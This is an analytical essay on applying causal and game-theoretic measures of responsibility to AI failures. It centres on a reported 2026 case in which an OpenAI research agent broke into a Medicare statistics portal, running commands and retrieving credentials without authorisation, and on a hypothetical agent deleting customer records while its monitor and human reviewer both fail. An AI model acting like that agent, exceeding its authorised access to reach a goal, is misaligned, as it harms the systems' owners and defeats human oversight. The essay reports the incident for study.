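# Can Cooperative Game Theory Fairly Assign Blame for AI Safety Failures?

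## What is being shared out when an AI system does harm

Responsibility attribution is the problem of deciding who or what answers for an outcome, and to what degree, when several people or things contributed to it. Courts have long faced this problem over road accidents, fires and shootings. It is awkward for AI systems because one failure can involve the training data, the model, the software that monitors the model and the people meant to oversee all of these. Three families of measures are candidates for dividing responsibility: counterfactual tests of causation, graded degrees of causal responsibility, and the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory (the mathematics of what groups produce together and how their members might split it). Using any of them requires specifying what is being divided, because people use the word "responsibility" for at least four different things.

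### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a government web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, as well as to produce text. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which is correct in United States time. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but acknowledged that its direct implications were minor.

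The task behind it was a dull one. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, meant for internal use only, without the full set of safeguards that its public products have. As Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports, the company had asked the model how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics and had trouble finding them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built on documents tabled in parliament, has the agent first trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through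 the public reporting page, with no account or password. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. (The company's first email to Services Australia had also reported no evidence of access to credentials, so its account of the damage changed within three weeks.)

Quite a few contributors are available for blame, or for something like blame:

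- The model, which took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.
- The training. OpenAI draws its tasks from a broad collection of research questions so that a model learns to find and analyse public information. Practice of this kind could plausibly also strengthen a habit of pressing on when the obvious route is closed, though nobody has published evidence that it did so here.
- The people at OpenAI who ran the model with reduced safeguards and a live internet connection.
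- The missing controls. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote the company on its repairs: it has blocked live internet access in these research environments, and its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review.
- Services Australia, whose portal had the hole in it.

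How much belongs to the last of these is in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes a review of archived versions of the site. Their code pointed the statistics service to an unauthenticated endpoint, a server address that responds to requests without checking who sent them. On that evidence, the agent may not have needed a workaround. But the review came out before OpenAI's fuller account, when neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Running commands on a server and writing files to it also goes well beyond following a link. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, but it is less certain how much the agent had to do to exploit it.

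OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. These delays cannot have caused the access in June, but they did mean that Services Australia closed the hole later. If the harm is that a government server stayed vulnerable until mid-September, the people who were slow to write and those who were slow to read both contributed to it. Any division of responsibility therefore has to specify the harm first, because the list of contributors depends on it.

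### Four senses of responsibility

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. Causal responsibility doesn't imply fault, and almost anything can have it, including a dataset, a line of configuration or a thunderstorm.

Deserving blame is different from causing harm, and either can occur without the other. Blame depends on what someone knew or should have known, and on what they would have had to give up to act better. *Causation in the Law*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that the law condemns attempts and conspiracies even when they fail, so a person can be guilty without having caused any harm. It also gives the case of a man who pays another to kill his enemy. The killer is the "principal" and the man who paid is the "accomplice", even if the accomplice is the boss and by far the more culpable.

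Owing compensation is a form of what lawyers call liability. *Causation in the Law* treats legal responsibility as a condition of liability. Something has gone wrong, someone has to answer for it, and depending on the answer that person may have to pay. Only a legal person, such as a human being, a corporation or a state, can be liable. Nobody has suggested that the OpenAI agent should owe compensation, however large its causal part. A party can also owe compensation for harm to which it contributed nothing. An employer answers for the torts (civil wrongs) of employees, and an owner sometimes answers for an animal or a machine. Lawyers say that such a party "bears the risk" of what another person or thing contributes.

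The last sense is the right place to make a repair, which is what engineers usually have in mind when they trace a failure to a component. This is a judgment about where a change would most easily or most reliably prevent the same failure in future, and whoever controls that place may be entirely innocent. When Services Australia hardened its portal in September, for example, it was not admitting fault.

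### How the purpose changes the division

These senses matter because people use assignments of responsibility for different purposes, and a division that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

Organisations can decide what to repair without dividing blame into percentages. If closing the hole in the portal would have been enough to prevent the breach, and so would cutting the agent off from the live internet, a sensible organisation that controlled both would make both repairs. After the breach, OpenAI restricted its networks and Services Australia fixed its server, and neither had to work out first whether its share of the blame was 30 per cent or 70. Percentages could even mislead, because the party with a small share may have the fault that is quickest to fix.

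Compensation does call for percentages, because the payments ought to add up to the victim's loss. On the Medicare case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed funding to improve cyber defences and set up a local response task force. This is an attempt to make amends, but it pays for future protection and does not reimburse anyone's measured loss.

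Punishment depends on blame, which has no fixed total. If two companies were both reckless, identifying the second does not halve the guilt of the first. A government review prompted by the June breach suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model, sees it engage in harmful conduct, and has not taken reasonable steps to stop that harm. Guilt would then depend on the quality of the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, was talking about knowledge when he said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". ABC News notes that it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law.

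Charges designed to deter can differ most from the actual harm, because they can exceed it and can fall on conduct that caused none of it. The AI regulator that Australia plans to set up could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, yet late reporting added nothing to what the agent did in June. Albanese thinks a similar incident elsewhere could be far more serious, so a penalty that matched the minor direct effects of this one would probably deter nobody.

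A single set of numbers is unlikely to serve all four purposes. Compensation most clearly requires dividing a fixed total into shares, so it is the natural use for a formula that does this.

### Counterfactuals, parties and baselines

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. OpenAI made one when it said that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity. Nobody can rerun past events such as those in June, so the evidence for a counterfactual is always indirect. In this case, one could run the current monitoring on the recorded activity and see whether it raises an alarm. Courts also rely on counterfactuals. According to *Causation in the Law*, they have traditionally asked whether the outcome would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

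A party is anything that can receive a share of responsibility, such as a dataset, a component of a model, an agent, a person, or a firm. A party need not have intentions or a strategy, though the game theorists' term, "player", suggests both.

To find out what difference a party made, one has to imagine its contribution replaced by something else, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can change who counts as having caused the harm. Consider a motorist who injures someone while driving negligently. In many legal systems, it must be shown that the injury resulted from her negligence, not just from her driving, so the baseline is the same journey driven carefully. If the baseline were instead the road without her car, every motorist in a collision would count as having caused it, even one stopped at a red light.

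The Medicare breach allows similar choices of baseline. One could compare OpenAI's conduct with the same experiment run on cached web pages, or with no experiment. For Services Australia, the baseline could be a properly secured portal or no portal. If it is no portal, the agency contributed to the breach simply by publishing statistics online, much as a bank contributes to a robbery by opening a branch. That counterfactual is true, but it doesn't help decide who should pay.

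### What to ask of a fair division

Once the harm, the parties and the baselines are settled, three requirements on the shares have obvious appeal. The axioms behind the Shapley value include a formal version of each.

The shares should add up to the total being divided. If a customer loses $100,000, the parties' shares should sum to $100,000, so that no part of the loss goes uncovered and none is recovered twice. This requirement is compelling for compensation. It is doubtful for blame, since there is no fixed quantity of blame to divide, and it has little meaning for repair.

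Parties who are alike should get the same share, whatever their names or budgets, but whether they are alike depends on whether the shares measure causal contribution or blame. Two overseers whose conduct made the same difference to the harm are alike in causal contribution, but they may differ in blame if one knew of the danger and the other had no way of knowing.

Few people would dispute that a party that changed nothing should bear no share of the blame, but "changed nothing" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the party made no difference given what everyone else actually did. On the strong reading, it would have made no difference whatever the others did. The strong reading excuses far fewer parties, because a party that made no difference in the actual case might have decided the outcome if the others had behaved better.

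### The deleted records

A small hypothetical case makes these comparisons exact. A company uses a coding agent on its customers' systems, with two layers of oversight: an automated monitor that flags dangerous commands, and a human reviewer who acts on the flags. (OpenAI's improved monitoring also detects a problem first and then urgently calls staff.) The agent issues a command that deletes a customer's records. The monitor fails to flag it, but the reviewer had stopped reading flags some time before and would not have seen the flag anyway.

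The parties are the agent (A), the monitor (M) and the human reviewer (H). Each party's baseline is what it should have done: the agent finishes its task without issuing the destructive command, the monitor flags any such command, and the reviewer reads every flag and stops the command before it runs. Stopping the command requires both the monitor and the reviewer to do their part, so a failure by either one lets it run.

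A coalition is a set of parties who act as they actually did while the other parties follow the baseline. With three parties there are eight coalitions. The harm function v assigns to each coalition S the resulting harm, v(S), which here is 1 if the customer loses the records and 0 otherwise.

| Coalition S (parties acting as they actually did) | What happens | Harm v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | The agent issues no destructive command, and the oversight works | 0 |
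| {A} | The monitor flags the command, and the reviewer stops it | 0 |
| {M} | The monitor is faulty, but there is no command to miss | 0 |
| {H} | The reviewer reads nothing, but there is no command to stop | 0 |
| {A, M} | The reviewer is attentive, but no flag arrives | 1 |
| {A, H} | The monitor flags the command, and nobody reads the flag | 1 |
| {M, H} | Both layers of oversight fail, with no command to stop | 0 |
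| {A, M, H} | What actually happened: a command, no flag and no reader | 1 |

The formula v(S) = a × max(m, h) gives every entry in the table. Here a, m and h each equal 1 if the corresponding party is in the coalition S and 0 if it is not. If the records were worth $100,000, multiplying every entry by that sum would convert the table to dollars.

The table makes the simplifying assumptions that the reviewer cannot notice a bad command without a flag and always acts in time after seeing one. It also treats the two oversight faults as independent, so fixing one leaves the other unchanged. Real oversight faults are often linked. For example, a reviewer might have stopped reading flags because the monitor had raised hundreds of false alarms, in which case a better monitor would also have made the reviewer more attentive.

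Even so, the case is difficult. Fixing only the monitor would not have saved the records, because nobody would have read its flag. Fixing only the reviewer would not have saved them either, because there would have been no flag to read. If both layers had worked, the records would have survived the agent's command, but a fault in either layer would have been enough to lose them even with the other working.

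## Counterfactual tests of causation

The most direct way to find out who caused the loss of the customer's records is the but-for test, under which a party caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. To apply it, we imagine that one party behaved as it should have, keep everything else the same, and check whether the records survive. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases.

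In the table of coalitions, the harm is 0 without the agent's command ({M, H}), but it is still 1 when only the monitor's fault ({A, H}) or only the reviewer's fault ({A, M}) is corrected. By this test, the agent's command caused the loss of the records and the two oversight faults did not.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives an example of the same problem outside computing. Three people walking in the woods find an injured jogger stuck under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, and all three lift. If any one of them had stood aside, the other two would have managed, so no walker is a but-for cause of the rescue. No walker's effort was sufficient either, because nobody can lift the trunk alone, so no walker counts as a cause under either test, even though the jogger was freed.

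This is overdetermination, meaning that more causes were present than the outcome needed. The two oversight faults are another example, because the monitor and the reviewer form a chain that either fault could break. The but-for test works badly for such chains because it identifies neither fault as a cause. It works well when each layer is a backup for the other. If either layer could have stopped the command alone, the records would have been lost only if both failed, so each failure would have been a but-for cause.

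Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one cause does the harm before a second, which would also have done it, can take effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so neither throw is a but-for cause. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it. Under a better test, all three walkers must count as causes, and so must Suzy, but not Billy.

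Lawyers have tried to fix the but-for test. One fix is to describe the harm in more detail, for example as "shattering by Suzy's rock", which did depend on Suzy. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this assumes the answer. The same method could show that a victim's hat contributed to the injury, if the injury were described as one to a person in a hat. Another fix, familiar in German law, is to remove the competing conditions together. If the outcome survives the removal of either one but not of both, each is a cause. This gives a sensible result for the monitor and the reviewer, but it wrongly makes Billy a cause. Wright and Puppe add that it can also count conditions with no bearing on the outcome, since a group that contains the real causes stays necessary whatever else is added to it.

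### The NESS test

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a more thorough alternative, which Richard Wright later developed in detail as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a party caused the harm if its conduct was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. The conduct has to be necessary only within that set, so it can count as a cause even if other conditions would have produced the harm without it.

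Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak and a strong version of the test. Under the weak version, a party's conduct is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without that conduct. The strong version also requires every other member to be necessary to the set's sufficiency. Any two of the three walkers form a sufficient set in which both are necessary. Each walker belongs to two such pairs, so all three helped to free the jogger. If a child was picking up twigs nearby, two walkers plus the child would be an acceptable set under the weak version but not the strong one. The child is not a cause under either version, because the child is never necessary to a set's sufficiency. Both versions identify the same causes here, since removing the unnecessary members from a weak set always leaves a set that meets the strong version.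 The choice between them matters when someone counts the sets to measure how much each party contributed.

For the deleted records, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, M} and {A, H}, which pair the command (A) with either oversight fault (M or H). A, M and H each belong to at least one set, so all three pass the test.

Pre-emption is harder for NESS, because much depends on what "sufficient" means. Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and Pamela's drinking the tea seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that this addition makes the set no more sufficient, because once Pamela drinks the poison, she dies whether or not she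 survives until it takes effect.

Wright and Puppe draw a finer distinction between conditions that merely guarantee an outcome under the laws of nature and conditions that complete the particular process that produces it. If an axe wielder beheads someone who has already swallowed a lethal dose of poison, the process of death by bleeding is complete, but the process of death by poisoning is not. This distinction seems right, and it clears Claire. But it requires stating what the process is and when it is complete, and Halpern thinks any precise statement will need a model of how each event depends on the others.

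### Structural equations and the Halpern-Pearl definitions

Such a model consists of variables and structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and it runs in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

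In the running case, let a, m and h equal 1 for what the agent, the monitor and the reviewer actually did and 0 for their baselines, as before. Three equations describe the rest:

- flag = a × (1 − m). A flag appears only if there is a destructive command and the monitor works.
- stop = flag × (1 − h). Stopping the command takes both a flag and a reader.
- loss = a × (1 − stop). The records disappear if the command runs.

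When a, m and h all equal 1, there is no flag and no stop, and a loss occurs. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a × max(m, h), so the equations reproduce the whole table and also show how each outcome comes about.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a definition of causation on models like this. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the original version, from 2001. In words, a party's conduct caused the harm if it meets these conditions:

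1. The conduct and the harm both happened.
2. (a) There is some contingency under which the harm depends on the conduct. A contingency sets variables off the causal path to chosen values, which may differ from the actual ones. (b) Under that contingency, the actual conduct still produces the harm, even if one puts any of the variables on the causal path back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise Suzy's throwing a rock and sneezing would be a cause of the broken bottle.)

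Condition 2(a) is a but-for test that allows background conditions to be changed. On its own it would be far too permissive, because Billy's throw does matter if Suzy never threw. Condition 2(b) excludes such cases. To apply it, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits: Suzy's hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and "Billy's rock hits" is restored to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails 2(b). Suzy's throw passes because, if Billy does not throw, her rock breaks the bottle no matter which variables are restored to their actual values.

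Halpern and Pearl tightened condition 2(b) in 2005 to require that the harm also occur when one applies only part of the contingency. The change addresses a case in which A loads a gun for B, who never fires, and C then loads and fires another gun, killing a prisoner. The original definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, but the updated one does not.

All three parties in the running case are causes under both versions. The loss depends on the agent without any contingency, on the monitor if the reviewer is attentive, and on the reviewer if the monitor works. The safeguard does not rule out the reviewer as a cause, because restoring the flag to its actual value means there is no flag, and the records are still lost. The NESS test gives the same result, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) helps explain why. It gives conditions under which a version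 of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet them.

A later version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), restricts the contingencies that can be considered. Other variables can be held at their actual values but never changed. Suzy is still a cause, because if "Billy's rock hits" is held at no and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stands. The monitor is no longer a cause by itself, because fixing it would have made a difference only with an attentive reviewer, and the reviewer was not attentive. The reviewer is not a cause by itself either. But switching both to their baselines saves the records, so the two faults together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part" of a cause. The agent is still a cause by itself. The modified version can distinguish a harm that needed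 both of two faults from a harm that needed only one of them, while the older versions give the same verdict in both cases.

### Did the reviewer's inattention cause anything?

The reviewer's obvious defence is that there was nothing to read. Paying attention would have changed nothing that day, and the inattention would have mattered only if the monitor had been working.

One of Halpern's examples makes this kind of imagining seem unreasonable. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and never added the poison. The victim survives. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote caused the survival because the victim would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. Most people would say that the antidote did nothing, and the reviewer can argue that they, too, should not be counted as a cause.

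However, whoever answers for the monitor can make the same plea, since nobody would have read its flag. If both pleas succeed, each failure of oversight becomes an excuse for the other. The reviewer's case also differs from the bodyguard's. Halpern reviews a refinement, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that admits a contingency only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what people are supposed to do. This rules out poisoned coffee with no antidote but allows a working monitor and an attentive reviewer, because the company was supposed to have both. The reviewer's inattention therefore still counts as a cause.

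The same restriction also limits how many omissions count as causes. If one of a hospital's 100 doctors is responsible for treating a patient and nobody does, only that doctor's omission counts. Similarly, the company's accountant didn't read the flags, but that omission doesn't count because reading them wasn't the accountant's job.

A better defence for the reviewer looks at the order in which the oversight operates. Suppose that flags reach the reviewer as alerts. The process then broke down at the monitor, before the reviewer had any part to play, and the reviewer is in Billy's position. But suppose instead that flags wait in a queue, which the reviewer has to open. Nobody opened it, so the monitor's silence never came into play, and now the monitor is in Billy's position. (Courts have met this second pattern in cases about defective brakes that the driver never pressed.)

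Both stories can go into the equations. The flag equation stays as it was, and the verdicts are those of the modified definition:

| How flags reach the reviewer | Further variable | Equation for the loss | Monitor's fault | Reviewer's inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | stop = flag × (1 − h) | a × (1 − stop) | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| As alerts | ignored = flag × h | a × max(1 − flag, ignored) | Cause | Not a cause |
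| In a queue | empty = (1 − h) × (1 − flag) | a × max(h, empty) | Not a cause | Cause |

In the alert version, the reviewer never ignored a flag, because none came. If we hold that fact fixed, repairing the monitor saves the records. In the queue version, it never happened that the reviewer looked and found nothing. If we hold that fixed, making the reviewer attentive saves the records. All three sets of equations yield the same eight outcomes, so no method that uses only the table of harms can tell them apart.

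Halpern gets a similar result for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Adding one variable for "the match alone started it" leaves the lightning as the only cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, since the choice of variables expresses what the investigators care about. But it looks uncomfortably like the fix that Wright and Puppe rejected, which builds the answer into the description of the injury. Halpern concedes something close to this about the bottle, saying that a variable that records whose rock shattered it "borders on cheating".

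A reasonable rule is to admit a variable only if someone could check it without first deciding who was the cause. Whether the software sent alerts or filled a queue meets this test, because an engineer could look it up. The running case leaves this open, so the first row of the table, which treats the two faults alike, seems the right default. Evidence of an alert system would be a good reason to drop the reviewer from the causes of this loss, but not to leave the reviewer's habits as they are.

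### Repairs without shares

These tests are most useful for deciding what to change. Under the modified definition and the first set of equations, the agent's command is one cause among the parties, and the two oversight faults together are the other. These match the only two minimal repairs, which are stopping the agent from issuing such commands and fixing both oversight layers. The but-for test identifies only the agent's command.

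Hardware engineers already use the Halpern-Pearl definition in this way. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a tool in IBM's RuleBase, a system for checking chip designs against their specifications. When a design fails, the checker produces a trace of signals that shows the failure, which can be long and hard to read. The tool marks with red dots the values that caused it. (It computes an approximate set of causes, because the exact calculation takes too long for interactive use.)

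Chockler also shows that a plain but-for check can miss causes. Suppose a specification requires the system to grant every request eventually, and the trace has one request followed by three grants. Deleting any single grant leaves the requirement satisfied, so none of the grants counts as a cause under the but-for check, but all three do under the Halpern-Pearl definition. Developers who replay an agent's run with one step changed are making a but-for check, and can miss causes for the same reason.

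Counterfactual tests do not divide a loss among its causes. Chockler and Halpern compare two elections with eleven voters. In an 11–0 victory, no single vote is a but-for cause of the result, but in a 6–5 victory, each of the winner's six votes is. Holding every but-for cause responsible for the whole result would therefore assign no responsibility in the first election and six times the total in the second.

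The same problem arises with the deleted records. If the reviewer had been attentive, the agent and the monitor would both have been but-for causes, and a $100,000 loss would have produced $200,000 in charges. If two agents had each issued the same destructive command with no oversight in place, neither would have been a but-for cause, and the customer would have recovered nothing. In the actual case, the total charge happens to equal the loss, but all of it falls on the agent, which is software.

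All three parties are causes under NESS and the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, but these tests don't assign them weights. The agent's command belongs to both minimal sufficient sets and each oversight fault to only one. That may be a reason to give the agent more weight, but the tests don't provide a way to calculate how much. Chockler and Halpern get a number in the voting example by counting how many other voters would have had to switch sides for a given vote to decide the election.

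## Degrees of causal responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turned their count of switching voters into a general measure. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the harm depend on that party. A but-for cause gets 1, because nothing else has to change first, and a party that is not a cause gets 0.

In a 6–5 election, each of the six people who voted for the winner has degree 1, and each of the five who voted for the loser has degree 0. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could reverse the result, so k is 5 and every voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, k is 500 and every voter has degree 1/501.

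The agent's degree of responsibility for the deleted records is 1, because its command is a but-for cause of the loss. The monitor and the reviewer each have a degree of 1/2, because correcting either one's fault would prevent the loss only if the other's were also corrected.

These degrees add up to 2, so charging each party its degree multiplied by the loss would collect twice the loss. The but-for test can also produce this overcharge. The definition does not fix the total, which is 11/6 in the 11–0 election.

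The measure is better suited to planning repairs, because k+1 is the size of the smallest joint repair that needs this party's part. That size is one for the agent and two for each oversight layer. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure similarly to test designs for fault tolerance. If a component has degree 1 for a system's success, its failure alone brings the system down. If it has degree 1/3, the system can survive two failures.

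The number can also depend on how finely the model describes events. For the broken bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. Suzy gets 1/2 because her throw is decisive only after one change, Billy not throwing. But if the model also includes whether each rock hits, holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, "no", makes Suzy's throw decisive without any changes, so her degree is 1. To get back to 1/2, they have to exclude the case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses, on the grounds that Billy never misses.

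The same thing happens with the deleted records if flags reach the reviewer as alerts. The reviewer's degree of responsibility falls to 0 and the monitor's rises to 1. The monitor's degree returns to 1/2 only if we exclude the strange situation in which a flag arrives and the reviewer isn't reading flags, yet the flag is not ignored.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Degree of responsibility is calculated from the known facts. Chockler and Halpern base degree of blame on what the party believed before acting. It is the average of the party's degree of responsibility in every situation the party considered possible, weighted by the probability the party gave each one.

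Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live ammunition and the rest hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live round. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live round has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live round has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0.

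The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs go into the average. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if we use the doctor's actual beliefs at the time. A lawyer might reply that the danger is well documented and the doctor should have known about it, which would make the degree high. One can also use the doctor's beliefs after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant.

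The definition gives a slightly odd result for the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer thought there was a 1% chance that the agent would issue a destructive command and a 90% chance that the monitor would flag it. If the monitor works, the loss depends on the reviewer alone, so the reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1. If the monitor fails, it is 1/2. The reviewer's degree of blame for not reading flags is therefore 0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.0095.

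This is tiny mainly because the reviewer thought destructive commands were rare. If the reviewer had been sure that one was coming, the degree of blame would be 0.95, nearly twice the reviewer's actual degree of responsibility. If the reviewer had also known that the monitor was broken, it would be only 1/2. The lower figure makes sense in the model because there is little point in watching for flags from a broken monitor. In real life, such a reviewer should have told someone about the monitor, but the model has no variable for that. It also leaves out how burdensome it would have been for the reviewer to be attentive, which later measures of blameworthiness include.

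### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees wanted shares that add up to 1, and they built them from the NESS test. They accept that a party's conduct is either necessary to a particular sufficient set or not, with no degrees in between. Consider a committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a motion. If only the first two vote in favour, the motion passes, and the member with 35 votes is no more a cause than the member with 20, because the motion needed both. But the number of sufficient sets to which a party's conduct is necessary can vary, so Braham and van Hees count these sets for each party and divide by the total for all parties.

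The deleted records have three sufficient sets:

| Sufficient set | Members necessary to it | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| {A, M} | A and M | Yes |
| {A, H} | A and H | Yes |
| {A, M, H} | A only | No |

If we count only minimal sufficient sets, as the strong NESS test requires, the agent scores 2 and the monitor and the reviewer score 1 each, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If we count every sufficient set in which a party is necessary, as the weak test allows, the agent scores 3 and the others still score 1 each, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The agent's share of a $100,000 loss is therefore $10,000 larger under the weak test.

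Braham and van Hees prefer to count all the sets, and they use another committee to show why. It has five members, and a proposal passes if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. Everyone votes for it. Member 1 belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, which contains nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three. Counting minimal sets therefore gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. This is perverse, because member 1 can do alone whatever the others can do together. A powerful party needs few partners, so it appears in few minimal sets and gets a smaller share. When we count all the sets, member 1 is necessary in 11 of them and each of the others in 3, which gives shares of 11/23 and 3/23.

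The same committee shows a weakness in 1/(k+1), which uses only the size of the smallest set of changes that would make a member decisive and ignores how many such sets there are. Member 1 would be decisive if any two of the other four switched, which gives six possible pairs. Member 2 would be decisive if member 1 and one of the remaining three switched, which gives only three. In both cases k is 2, so all five members have degree 1/3. This is harmless for someone who wants to know how many faults to fix, but it is a serious defect in a formula for dividing a bill, because member 1 would pay no more than anyone else.

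Counting all the sets is also awkward. The agent's extra tenth comes entirely from {A, M, H}, which differs from {A, M} only by a reviewer who adds nothing to it. Braham and van Hees argue correctly that it is still a distinct event, but it isn't obvious why such an event should cost anyone $10,000. Their shares also add up to 1 only because they divide by the total count. The measure is a rescaled Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power.

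Grouping the parties differently also changes the shares. If one company answers for both the agent and the monitor, and we treat it as a single party, its conduct is enough to lose the records whatever the reviewer does, so the company's share is 1 and the reviewer's is 0. Braham and van Hees noticed this problem in a case of three firms that each dump a lethal toxin into a river. Each has a share of 1/3, but if one firm buys another's business and the dumping goes on as before, the simple count gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each. Braham and van Hees propose calculating shares for separate actions and then adding up those that belong to the same party. The buyer then gets 2/3, and in the records case the company gets 4/5 and the reviewer 1/5.

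### The two assassins

These formulas disagree, and some philosophers suspect that there is nothing for them to measure. Bernstein's puzzle in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* shows why. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim, who dies. In one version, one bullet would have been enough. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy, and it takes both. Did each assassin contribute more to the death in one version than in the other?

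Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when one bullet is enough to kill the victim and 1 when it takes both. This fits the fact that, in the second case, the victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired. But one can also argue that each assassin is more responsible when one bullet is enough, because each has then done everything needed to kill the victim rather than only half. Bernstein finds both arguments natural and knows of no principled rule for choosing between them.

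The choice matters because of what Bernstein calls Proportionality, the principle that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much the agent actually contributed to it. The assassins have the same intentions and pull the same triggers in both versions, and they know nothing about the victim's constitution. If Proportionality is true and their contributions differ between the versions, each assassin's responsibility depends on luck.

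The philosopher Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, draws a more drastic conclusion from the same conflict:

1. If causal contributions came in degrees, several equally plausible criteria could measure them. Two of these are how close a cause comes to being necessary for the effect and how close it comes to being sufficient.
2. These criteria sometimes give conflicting verdicts, and no principle can settle the conflict.
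3. That is unacceptable, so causal contributions don't come in degrees.

Sartorio gives the example of a dish made with black beans, though any beans would have done, and a little cilantro, which nothing else could replace. The beans are the larger contribution, but the cilantro is indispensable. Sartorio says it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, all things considered.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that conflicts between criteria for degrees of causation do not show that the degrees are an illusion. Utilitarianism and Kant's categorical imperative also conflict about which actions are right, yet hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. This is a fair reply to the claim that degrees of causation do not exist, but it is less helpful to someone who has to divide a bill and needs to know which criterion to use.

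Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, deny that the conflict is beyond settling. They ask which criterion suits judgments of moral responsibility, and they choose sufficiency because closeness to necessity fails in two simpler cases. Suppose ten units of a chemical will kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both contributions are necessary, so 1/(k+1) gives both companies degree 1, though the company that dumped nine units seems much more responsible. (Braham and van Hees can get 9/10 and 1/10 here by treating each unit as a separate action.)

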